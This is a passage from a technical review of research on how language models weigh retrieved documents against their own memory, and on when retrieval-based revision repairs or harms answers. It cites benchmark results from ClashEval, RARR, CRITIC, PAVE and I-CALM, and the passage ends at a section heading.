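*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models choose between a document and their memory, using more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Six models first answered from memory, then answered again with an excerpt that contained either the reference answer or an altered one. The changes ranged from subtle to absurd. Altered numbers were 0.1 to 10 times the reference answer, and the name "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

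| Model | Memory right, document false: kept memory | Followed document | Gave neither answer | Memory wrong, document right: followed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
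| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o dropped a correct answer in favor of a false document about twice as often as Claude Opus, yet the two were almost equally good at accepting true documents. So a model can reject many false documents without becoming less likely to accept true ones that correct its mistakes.

The figures aren't estimates of how often false pages mislead users, because the researchers deliberately included far more errors than an ordinary search would return. The standard prompt also told the models to use the retrieved text to answer the question, so some of them may simply have been following instructions. GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions correctly from memory, so relying on documents would usually be sensible for it.

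The table and the benchmark's accuracy score both leave out cases where memory and document are both wrong. In one such case, the reference answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but kept 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The model could reject 300 mg as implausible, but it lacked the accurate memory needed to reject a plausible dose like 45 mg.

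#### What tips the balance

Models followed documents less often when they were more confident in their original answers. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by token probability in the three models that made it available. For every rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the remembered answer, the models followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. Even the largest of these drops is fairly small, so a confident model could still adopt a false answer from a document.

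Ni and colleagues found the same tendency in an independent test. They replaced the right answer in each document with the name "Tom", and three models were more likely to be misled when they had expressed less certainty. But the models relied heavily on the documents at every level of certainty.

A system can use token probabilities to choose between an answer based on a document and one from memory. Wu and colleagues generated both and kept the one with the higher average token probability, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Models tend to give very high probabilities to answers they can copy from a document, so the researchers also compared each answer's percentile rank among answers of the same kind. This raised accuracy to 75.4%. GPT-4o wrongly followed documents about two-thirds less often. It wrongly kept its own answer four times as often, but that error was still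 less common.

Adding related documents can make a model less likely to follow a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four, GPT-4o's rate of following the false answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and the extra text lowered its accuracy with a correct document from 93.9% to 84.3%.

Whether a model follows a false document over its memory also depends on how experimenters write the document. In the studies that Huang reviews, models often kept the answer they remembered when researchers swapped one name for another in a passage. They were much more receptive to a false answer when it came in a coherent account written to support it. A single percentage therefore can't describe how strongly a model prefers documents to memory.

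Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to label each passage with its source. In an experiment with ASTUTE RAG, labels distinguishing retrieved passages from ones the model had written itself raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA. A label can show that two passages have different origins, but not which one is right. Huang also warns against treating repetition as corroboration, because several websites that give the same date may have copied it from one article.

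### Relevant documents that lack the answer

An accurate document can still cause an error. Suppose a search for the theatre's opening year returns a history of the building that covers its architect, its seating and a renovation in 1934, but doesn't give the opening date. The page is relevant, and it gives the model several details it could use to construct a wrong answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relevance from sufficiency. By its definition, a context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

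The test doesn't require the correct answer, so a system can apply it before it knows whether its own answer is right. For the same reason, the test can detect missing evidence but not false evidence, so a page with a false date still counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to apply the test automatically. Its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It rated the supplied context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a dataset whose questions require several connected facts.

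Models abstained less often when they had documents:

| Model | Abstentions without documents | Abstentions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is desirable, since many documents did contain the answer. Gemini refused every question without documents, probably more because of the prompt than because of gaps in its memory. More worryingly, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

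A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would discard many right answers. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Often they already had the fact in memory. In other cases the document supplied one missing link, or the question offered only two options and the model could guess.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. They used both to predict whether an answer would be a hallucination, by fitting a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability from several inputs. The system abstained when the predicted risk passed a chosen threshold. For some models and levels of abstention, the answers it did give were up to 10% more accurate than when it used confidence alone. Adding the label didn't help with Gemma 27B on Musique, because the model got so few questions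 right.

#### Why related documents can be worse than random ones

Ren and colleagues had earlier compared documents with different degrees of relevance on Natural Questions. They gave the models ten documents for each question and measured how often the answer was right and how often the model declined beforehand:

| Documents | ChatGPT: right | ChatGPT: declined | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: declined |
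|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 57.4% | 34.6% | 15.2% |
| Contain a right answer | 50.0% | 22.6% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Closely related, no right answer | 16.2% | 42.0% | 21.6% | 39.2% |
| Loosely related, no right answer | 18.4% | 60.2% | 24.4% | 61.2% |
| Random, no right answer | 24.8% | 91.0% | 34.4% | 71.4% |

Random documents barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, probably because they were easy to identify as irrelevant to the question. Closely related documents without the right answer lowered its accuracy by 13 points. The prompt allowed the models to ignore the documents.

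With closely related documents, ChatGPT became more willing to answer than it had been with no documents, even though its accuracy halved. GPT-4 became more cautious, declining 39.2% of the questions instead of 15.2%, but it still declined far fewer than it got wrong. Whether an unhelpful document makes a model more willing to guess therefore depends on the model as well as the document.

### How retrieval changes the knowledge boundary

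Retrieval lets a model answer questions it can't answer from memory, and it can also help the model judge its answers more accurately. Without documents, GPT-4 rated 90.2% of its answers to Natural Questions as correct, but only 34.6% were. With realistic search results, it rated 66.4% as correct, and 43.6% were. This reduced the gap from 56 points to 23. Ren and colleagues conclude that retrieval makes models more aware of their knowledge boundaries.

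Even after this improvement, GPT-4's verdicts with documents matched the grades only 50.9% of the time, while a program that called every answer wrong would have matched them 56.4% of the time. Llama 2 went from overconfident to underconfident. With documents, it rated only 5.2% of its answers as correct, although 33.4% were. Exact-match grading may have exaggerated GPT-4's overconfidence, but it can't explain Llama 2's shift.

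Documents best help a model recognise that a question has no answer when they say so. Xie and colleagues sorted unanswerable questions by the evidence the search returned. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every document indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a famous unsolved problem is easier to recognise and more likely to have pages that describe it as unsolved.

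Such documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned for unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because people mostly write about what they know. A town's website may describe the theatre's renovation in detail, but it probably won't mention that nobody recorded when the theatre opened. A model that finds no opening year can't easily tell whether the date is unrecorded or its search missed it, and by then it has read about 1934.

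## Editing a draft with retrieved evidence

A system can also search after it has written an answer. It looks up the claims in the draft and weighs what it finds against them. If the draft says a theatre opened in 1931, the system has to find a page about the same event and decide how much of the draft to change.

### How RARR checks and edits a draft

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, describe an early system that edits text from any language model without access to its parameters. It uses PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, for every step except the search:

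1. *Question generation.* PaLM reads the draft and writes questions about the facts in it. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions so as to miss fewer claims.
2. *Search.* For each question, the system takes five web pages from Google and divides them into passages of four sentences. It keeps the passage that a separate model rates as most relevant.
3. *Agreement check.* PaLM writes down the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, then decides whether they agree.
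4. *Edit.* If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words that need to change and rewrites as little as possible. The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.

The system repeats the last two steps for each question, then attaches up to five passages to the revision as evidence.

One of the worked examples in PaLM's instructions is a draft paragraph about breathing, which says that a sleeping person switches nostrils about every 45 minutes. The question "How often do your nostrils switch?" leads to an article that gives an average of two hours. The check detects the conflict, and the edit changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest of the paragraph unchanged.

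Gao and colleagues measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that the attached evidence fully supports, according to human annotators. Preservation is

preservation = *I* × max(1 − *L*/*n*, 0)

where *I* is 1 if the revision completely keeps the draft's original intent and 0 otherwise, *L* is the number of single-character changes, and *n* is the draft's length in characters. The second measure is necessary because a system could get perfect attribution by replacing the draft with a copy of any web page.

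They tested RARR on three sets of 150 passages and compared it with EFEC, an older editing system:

| Text to edit | Sentences supported before editing | After RARR | After EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90.0% | 16.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 92.6% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a dialogue | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 95.6% | 39.7% |

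EFEC achieved higher attribution partly by cutting. It often reduced a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several.

After RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences in every set still lacked full support. RARR tends to keep claims that it can't find evidence for. Some of these don't need evidence, but others are hallucinations that remain because no page contradicts them. For example, RARR could easily keep a made-up opening year for an obscure theatre.

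Attribution doesn't measure correctness, so Gao and colleagues tested it roughly by having PaLM extract short answers from the factual passages before and after editing. RARR's edits improved the accuracy of these answers by roughly 5%. Every editing system they tried lowered accuracy on the chains of reasoning, by up to 2.6%.

### How a gap in knowledge enters at each step

The model writes its search questions from the draft, so a question can contain the draft's error as a premise. Suppose the draft claims that the theatre opened in 1931 with a performance of *Hamlet*. If the model asks "Which play opened the theatre in 1931?", a page about a 1931 production of *Hamlet* might seem to confirm the year. The model can avoid assuming the year by asking "When did the theatre open?" Chain-of-Verification, in which the model checks a draft from memory, also worked better with open questions.

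Gao and colleagues found that using a draft's own sentences as search queries can turn up sources that repeat the draft's claims. One draft said that California produces more peaches than Georgia or any other state, and searching for that sentence found an article that said the same. Searching for RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", found a newer article that named South Carolina. The newer article isn't necessarily right, but searching for the draft's sentence was much less likely to reveal any disagreement.

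A false claim can also go unchecked because the model generates no question about it. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 drafts and found that the questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of them, but missed at least one in the rest. A model may be less likely to generate questions about claims it is confident in, although Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

The search may also return a passage about the wrong thing, such as a theatre called the Regal in a different town. RARR made a similar mistake with the television series *In the Heat of the Night*. The draft was correct that the series aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that showed reruns much later, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV but kept the dates, which made the sentence false. The agreement check had found a real difference between the draft and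 the page, but resolving it required knowing that the page referred to a later broadcast.

Finally, an edit can add a detail that the passage doesn't support. In one test, Gao and colleagues switched off the agreement check, so that PaLM edited the draft after every search. A draft claimed that ocean currents had introduced the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved passage said that ballast water, which ships carry for stability, is a major route for invasive marine species. PaLM replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water", although the passage didn't mention the starfish. Without the check, the edits to factual answers changed more text and left less of it supported, according to automatic scores.

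Even a well-supported edit can leave a draft contradicting itself. In one draft, Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR retrieved evidence that he has four and corrected the number, but it kept the conclusion.

### Criticism with and without a search tool

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, test how much of the benefit comes from the search. Their method has a model write a draft, query Google and criticise the draft using short extracts from the results. The model then revises the draft, for up to three rounds. In a control version, the model writes the "evidence" itself from memory. The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy on 500 questions from each of three datasets:

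| Version | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Corrected without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Corrected with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Corrected with search, wrong drafts only | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |

Search added far more than self-criticism did. On HotpotQA, correction from memory gained 0.4 points and correction with search gained 7.6.

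For the last row, Gou and colleagues used an answer key to select only the incorrect drafts for correction. The gap between this row and the one above suggests that ordinary correction changed right answers to wrong ones on roughly 4% to 8% of the questions. On TriviaQA, these losses cancelled out most of the possible gain. Some of them may be artefacts of exact-match grading.

Later results are less clear about the value of search. Tie and colleagues tested RARR on a range of newer models and found that it gained an average of 4.7 points on HotpotQA, the same as Self-Refine, which doesn't search. Reflexion, whose score had fallen without its tools, gained 7.2 points with them. These averages don't show how many correct drafts each method made wrong.

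### How often retrieval repairs and harms a draft

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 25,870 factual questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Llama 3.1 8B first answered each question from memory. It then received its draft and five Wikipedia passages, with instructions to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer. A larger Llama model graded the draft and the revision.

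The researchers compared three ways of finding the passages. DPR searches by meaning, using numerical representations learned from examples. BM25 matches words. In the third setup, BM25 finds 100 candidates and a model called MonoT5 picks the best five.

| Retrieval | Drafts repaired | Drafts harmed | Draft accuracy | Accuracy if always revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 9.32% | 3.05% | 47.38% | 53.65% |
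| BM25 | 10.58% | 3.33% | 47.38% | 54.63% |
| BM25 with MonoT5 | 13.42% | 3.06% | 47.38% | 57.75% |

Revising every draft raised accuracy by 6.27 to 10.37 points. Better passage selection repaired more drafts but barely changed the number that revision harmed.

The percentages in the table are shares of all drafts. Revision repaired 18% to 26% of the wrong drafts and harmed 6% to 7% of the right ones. If DPR's repair and harm rates stayed the same, revising every answer would lower accuracy for a model that got more than about 73% of its drafts right.

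The rates depend on the questions. On TriviaQA, 78% of the drafts were right, but revising with DPR raised accuracy by 4.5 points because it repaired about 34% of the wrong drafts and harmed fewer than 4% of the right ones. Gemma 3 27B repaired about 16% and harmed fewer than 1% when it corrected TriviaQA answers without help. The models and procedures differ, but the comparison fits the idea that documents supply missing facts and can also lead a model to make new errors.

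#### How right answers are lost

In one of the harmed drafts, Llama correctly answered "Anne Boleyn" to the question "Who was the second wife of Henry VIII?" The top retrieved passage, about the film *The Private Life of Henry VIII*, described the execution of "his second wife, Anne Boleyn", followed by Henry's marriages to Jane Seymour and then Anne of Cleves. Llama changed its answer to "Anne of Cleves", even though the passage confirmed the draft.

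More often, the passages didn't contain the right answer. Asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Terminal*, Llama correctly named Sacha Gervasi. The search returned passages about *The Terminator*, and Llama switched to William Wisher Jr. Llama also correctly gave 1947 as the year of the Golden State Warriors' first championship, then changed it to 2015 after the search returned passages about the team's 2015 to 2018 seasons.

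Kashani Motlagh and colleagues counted how often this happened by searching the passages for the accepted answers:

| Passages containing the right answer | DPR | BM25 | BM25 with MonoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: right drafts harmed | 16.5% | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Three or more: right drafts harmed | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

A correct draft was roughly six to nine times as likely to become wrong when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. These cases accounted for more than half of the harm. The search for exact names may have missed passages that worded the answer differently.

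With MonoT5, fewer questions lacked a useful passage, but the model was more likely to abandon a correct draft on those that did. This may be because MonoT5's passages were more closely related to the question and so, as in earlier experiments, contained more convincing wrong answers.

In 78% to 86% of the harmed cases, the new wrong answer appeared in the passages. Llama had usually taken a real name or date from a document and used it to answer a question it didn't fit. A reader who checked only whether the answer appeared on the cited page would miss the error.

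#### Predicting the effect of a revision

A system could avoid some of this harm by deciding in advance which drafts to revise. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to make this decision. It read the question, the draft and the passages, and estimated the probability that revision would repair the draft and the probability that it would harm it. The system revised only if

probability of repair − probability of harm > *t*

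where *t* is the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions. The training data recorded what had actually happened to each draft.

This policy was 1.10 to 1.33 points more accurate than revising everything. It allowed 94% to 96% of the repairs, but also 38% to 46% of the harm. A perfect policy would have gained 3.05 to 3.33 points, so the trained one achieved 36% to 41% of that gain.

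Asking Llama whether each draft was true or false barely helped in choosing which drafts to revise. When the researchers revised only the doubtful ones, they revised 85% to 93% of the drafts and gained less than 0.1 points over revising them all. A model trained to predict whether the draft was right did better, gaining 0.6 to 1.1 points. Predicting the effect of the revision added another 0.2 to 0.7 points, but this difference was statistically reliable only for DPR.

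Most of the policy's success depended on the passages. When the researchers retrained it with passages from other questions, its gain over always revising fell to about 0.2 points. When they removed the draft instead, the gain fell to between 0.56 and 0.69 points. Deciding well whether to revise therefore requires judging whether the passages for a question give good reason to change its draft.

The published results count unchanged errors and fabricated replacements together, but some figures for BM25 allow a rough estimate. The policy changed the text of about 21% of all drafts. About 11% of all drafts were repaired or harmed, so about 10% changed without switching between right and wrong. These include both reworded right answers and new wrong answers, so the number of fabricated replacements could be anywhere from very small to nearly as large as the number of repairs.

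#### Starting again instead of revising

A system that has retrieved passages doesn't have to revise the draft. It can write a fresh answer from the passages without seeing the draft, then choose between the two. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a model to predict which of the available answers was right and compared these options:

| Option | DPR | BM25 | BM25 with MonoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
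| Always use the revision | 53.65% | 54.63% | 57.75% |
| Always use the fresh answer | 49.12% | 50.51% | 55.85% |
| Choose between draft and revision | 55.03% | 56.39% | 59.04% |
| Choose between draft and fresh answer | 57.08% | 58.33% | 61.14% |
| Perfect choice between draft and revision | 56.70% | 57.96% | 60.81% |

Fresh answers were less accurate than revisions overall, but choosing between the draft and the fresh answer was about 2 points more accurate than choosing between the draft and the revision. With the fresh answer as the alternative, the choice was about as accurate as always picking the better of the draft and the revision, which no real system could do.

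This is possible because the fresh answer doesn't depend on the draft. A revision often repeats the draft, so it tends to be wrong when the draft is wrong. Fresh answers introduce more new mistakes, but they are right more often on questions that the draft got wrong. Giving the chooser the revision as a third option didn't help. The revision was the only right answer on just 181 to 323 of the 25,870 questions, and the chooser failed to pick it on most of those.

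The advantage was larger for OLMo 3 7B, at 4.0 to 4.6 points. For that model, fresh answers alone were also more accurate than revisions alone. The comparison doesn't count the compute used to generate the extra answer, and the researchers didn't generate fresh answers for GPT-OSS-20B, the third model in the study.

#### Limits of the experiment

All the models were small by current standards. The largest, GPT-OSS-20B, has about 20 billion parameters and harmed only 1.24% to 1.64% of its drafts, about half the rate for Llama. Leading commercial models might harm even fewer, in which case a policy for deciding when to revise would help little. But they also store many more facts, so they would start with more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

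The same model wrote and revised each answer, the questions had short answers, and the passages came from a single Wikipedia collection. PopQA supplied 55% of the questions. The instructions forbade the model to answer "unknown", so it had to give a name or date even when neither its memory nor the passages contained the answer.

A language model graded all the answers. As a check, one person labelled 480 pairs of drafts and revisions and agreed with more than 90% of the grades. In that sample, revision repaired 8.5% of the drafts and harmed 5.7%, a net gain of 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 6.1). The automatic grader also found more harm in this sample than in the full test, so the higher harm rate probably reflects which questions were sampled.

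### Deleting, substituting or rewriting a claim

Longer texts give a system more choices about what to do with a doubtful claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three treatments of unsupported claims. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the parts that the documents didn't support.

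A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 texts as containing unsupported content. The researchers split these into 7,926 claims and had Qwen-2.5-32B estimate whether the source supported each one. If the probability of support was below 50%, the claim was eligible for repair, and 3,014 claims met this condition. The three treatments worked as follows:

- *Deletion* removed every eligible claim.
- *Substitution* tried to replace the claim with the most similar fragment of the source, and deleted it if the fragment failed a check.
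- *Rewriting* had a smaller model reword the claim to fit the source. If the new version failed the check, the system tried substitution and then deletion.

The check looked for names, dates and numbers that weren't in the source, and then tested again whether the source supported the text.

One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details. Substitution produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

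To measure the remaining errors, the researchers had language models judge whether each whole text still contained unsupported content. The table shows two of the judges, with some values calculated from the published differences:

| Treatment | Claims kept | Text kept | Still judged faulty by Qwen | Still judged faulty by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,926 | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Deletion | 4,912 | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
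| Substitution | 5,678 | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewriting | 6,284 | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Both judges labelled the fewest texts faulty after deletion, more after substitution and the most after rewriting, though Llama's difference between substitution and rewriting could be due to chance. A third judge, Gemma-2-27B, gave the same order but labelled more than 94% of the texts faulty under every treatment. Deletion removed more than a third of the writing, while rewriting kept the most text.

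Rewriting keeps more of the text because it can save the supported half of a claim, but the model often couldn't produce an acceptable rewrite. It proposed rewrites for 1,686 of the 3,014 claims, and only 913 passed the check. The system replaced another 459 claims with fragments of the source and deleted the remaining 1,642.

Replacing an unsupported claim with a sentence from the source doesn't guarantee that the new sentence serves the same purpose. In a restaurant description, this method replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The measure of how much text was kept counted the complaint as preserved content, even though it didn't describe the ambiance.

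#### Mistakes about which claims to repair

Even deletion depends on knowing which claims are wrong. Qwen was fairly good at ranking claims by how well the source supported them, with an AUROC of 0.88, but at the 50% threshold it flagged far too many. The researchers could match 2,584 of the flagged claims to the human annotations, and only 1,035 of these overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked as unsupported. Deletion therefore appears to have removed more sound claims than unsupported ones.

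The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the 176 texts in which annotators had found no errors. It deleted about a quarter of the writing in this group. The annotators may have missed some errors, but probably not enough to justify so many edits.

The judges had the same tendency. Before any repair, Qwen flagged 74% of those 176 texts as faulty, and Llama flagged 78%. The remaining error rates in the table are therefore probably too high, and part of the apparent improvement may come from removing sound claims that the judges would have wrongly flagged. The order of the treatments is more reliable than the size of their effects. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether readers found the repaired texts complete or useful, so the results can't show which treatment is best.

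### Checking the premises before fixing an answer

Another approach is to work out what the documents establish before committing to a draft. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, propose a procedure that starts with the retrieved passages:

1. The model extracts short, separate facts that bear on the question. For a traffic rule, these might include the rule, the condition under which it applies and an exception.
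2. It drafts an answer and a brief explanation from those facts.
3. A separate prompt gives the draft a score between 0 and 1 for how well the facts support it.
4. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the model revises the draft. Otherwise the system returns the draft unchanged.

RARR uses a draft written from the model's memory to decide what to search for, while PAVE retrieves evidence first and bases its draft on it. A user can inspect PAVE's facts and score to see why it kept or changed an answer.

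The researchers tested PAVE with GPT-4o mini on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. On PubMedQA, where the model answers biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe, accuracy rose from 71.2% with ordinary retrieval to 73.3%. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase in the supplied text, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 95.1%. Scoring the draft against the raw passages, without extracting facts first, raised accuracy to only 71.9% on PubMedQA and 63.6% on SQuAD.

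A closer comparison used 100 SQuAD questions. PAVE corrected 23 of the 25 errors made by the version without extracted facts and introduced one new error. The typical answer also shrank from 71 tokens to 2, the length of the reference answers. The grading was supposed to accept correct answers that were worded differently, but such a large change in length suggests that some of the improvement came from giving answers in the expected form. The experiment also lacked a version that extracted facts but never revised, so it doesn't show how much the revision step contributed.

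PAVE still depends on the model to choose the right facts. If the model leaves out the exception to a traffic rule, the remaining facts can fully support a wrong answer, and the score will be high. The researchers didn't measure how accurately the model extracted the facts, and they describe the work as preliminary. They also warn that a high score means only that the answer agrees with the retrieved evidence, which may be incomplete, outdated or biased.

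## Choosing to keep, revise, qualify or withdraw an answer

After a check, a system can keep the draft, replace it, qualify it with a word such as "probably", or withdraw it. The best choice depends on how likely each answer is to be right and how harmful a false answer would be compared with no answer.

### How the cost of an error changes the decision

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell a model in its prompt that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. As on AA-Omniscience, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1. This exceeds 0.4 only when *p* is above 0.7, so the model should give an answer it is 75% sure of and withhold one it is 65% sure of. In general, if a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when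 *p* is greater than (β + γ)/(α + β).

The same calculation applies to a draft that the model itself has flagged as wrong. In the TriviaQA experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, 75.5% of Gemma's drafts were right, and the model flagged about 2% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it would flag about 15 right ones and 78 wrong ones, so a flagged draft is right about 16% of the time. A replacement is right roughly 30% of the time, since about a third of the changes to wrong drafts produced a right answer and changing a right draft usually makes it wrong.

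| Points for right, wrong and withdrawn answers | Keep the draft | Replace it | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0.16 | **0.30** | 0 |
| 1, −1, 0 | −0.68 | −0.40 | **0** |
| 1, −1, 0.4 (I-CALM) | −0.68 | −0.40 | **0.40** |

Replacing the draft is always better than keeping it. Most benchmarks neither penalize errors nor reward withdrawing an answer, so replacing is the best choice on them, even though 70% of the replacements are false. Withdrawing is best once the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer. If a right answer earns one point and withdrawing earns none, replacing and withdrawing score the same when an error loses about 0.43 points.

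Under I-CALM's payoffs, Gemma should keep the drafts it approved, because about 82% of them were right. Keeping every approved draft and withdrawing every flagged one would score about 0.61 per question, compared with 0.58 for the revisions in the experiment and 0.51 for the original drafts. About 17% of all answers would still be wrong, because Gemma approved most of its errors.

These figures are based on the assumptions that every error does equal harm, that a withdrawal is equally valuable on every question, and that the system can't search for the answer. In practice, a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong date. If an error lost 20 times as many points as a right answer earned, and abstaining scored zero, answering would raise the expected score only when confidence was above 95%.

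The calculation also treats all flagged drafts alike. A model that could identify which replacements were most likely to be correct should give those and withdraw the rest, but Gemma's stated confidence barely predicted which ones would be correct. The result also depends on the model's knowledge. If it could recall enough of the facts to get more than 70% of its replacements right, replacing would score higher than withdrawing even under I-CALM's payoffs.

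I-CALM's payoffs don't cover qualified answers. Suppose a qualified answer earns 0.8 if it is right and loses 0.2 if it is wrong, because the reader relies on it less. Its expected score is then *p* − 0.2. The model should withdraw an answer below 60% confidence, qualify it between 60% and 80%, and state it plainly above 80%. A qualified replacement for a flagged draft would score 0.10, so withdrawing would still be better. But the model could report what it has found: "The theatre probably didn't open in 1931, but I don't know when it did."

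A method can improve a model's decisions to keep, revise, qualify or withdraw answers by giving it more facts or by making it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It can also just change how often the model answers. To tell these effects apart, researchers can make the model answer every question, which shows whether it has more knowledge. They can also compare methods that decline the same number of questions, which shows whether one is better at choosing which to decline.

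### Revising only when confidence is low

In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed an early way to keep a model from replacing correct answers. After the model answers, it receives a second prompt: "If you are very confident about your answer, maintain it. Otherwise, update your answer." If the model changes its answer, it receives a third prompt with instructions to review both versions and choose the better one.

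In a test with 100 GSM8K maths problems, GPT-3.5 gave consistent answers to 87 of them over repeated runs and inconsistent answers to the other 13. Prompting the model to find problems in its answers lowered accuracy on the consistent group from 82.8% to 77.4%, but raised it on the inconsistent group from 27.7% to 39.2%. Revising all the answers lowered overall accuracy from 75.6% to 72.4%, whereas revising only the inconsistent ones would have raised it to 77.1%.

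Across five tests, the full procedure raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9%, while the prompt that presumed errors lowered it to 82.5%. The full procedure raised Mistral-Medium's average only from 74.8% to 75.3%, while the prompt that presumed errors lowered it by 17 points. So most of the advantage over that prompt came from leaving right answers alone. The tests mainly measured reasoning. On the one that involved looking up facts, each of the four models got one or two more of the 100 questions right.

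This method relies on whatever sense of its own reliability the model already has, and gives it no new facts. Li and colleagues define that sense partly by the outcome, since they count a model as confident if it keeps its answer. The prompt also has no option to withdraw, so a model that lacks the fact has to keep its guess or make another. Even in the maths test, only 39% of the revised answers in the inconsistent group were right, below the 70% needed under I-CALM's payoffs.

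### Prompts that let a model decline

I-CALM adds three things to a factual question: a request for the model to state its confidence, a description of the payoffs, and five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The payoffs exist only as text, and the model's parameters don't change. Zong and colleagues then made the model guess the answers to the questions it had declined, to find out which answer each abstention had prevented.

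The table shows the results on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The numbers per 100 questions and the scores come from arithmetic on the published rates:

| Model | Answered: right, wrong | Declined: would have been right, wrong | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36, 20 | 9, 35 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48, 23 | 7, 23 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22, 23 | 5, 50 | 0.21 |

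All three models declined far more wrong answers than right ones. But each would have scored higher by declining every question, which gives a score of 0.40. The answers they gave were right 49% to 68% of the time, below the level at which answering scores better than declining.

Results under other payoffs confirm that the models don't calculate expected scores. When Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% confident, but the share of its errors that it withheld only changed from 48% to 47%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining, it should have declined every question, but it still gave 68% of its right answers.

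When the payoffs were removed from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and a larger share of its answers were wrong. When the request for confidence was removed, it answered only 25% and became worse at choosing which questions to decline.

When models had to guess rather than decline, their accuracy changed little between prompts, so I-CALM doesn't change what they know. It mostly makes them less willing to answer. To see whether it also helps them choose which questions to decline, Zong and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that declines the same number of questions, starting with those where the model's stated confidence is lowest. They measured how much more often each method declined wrong answers than right ones. I-CALM did 28.7% better on average, but it did 78% better with Llama, 16% better with Gemini and 8% worse with GPT-5 mini.

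#### Assessing the necessary facts first

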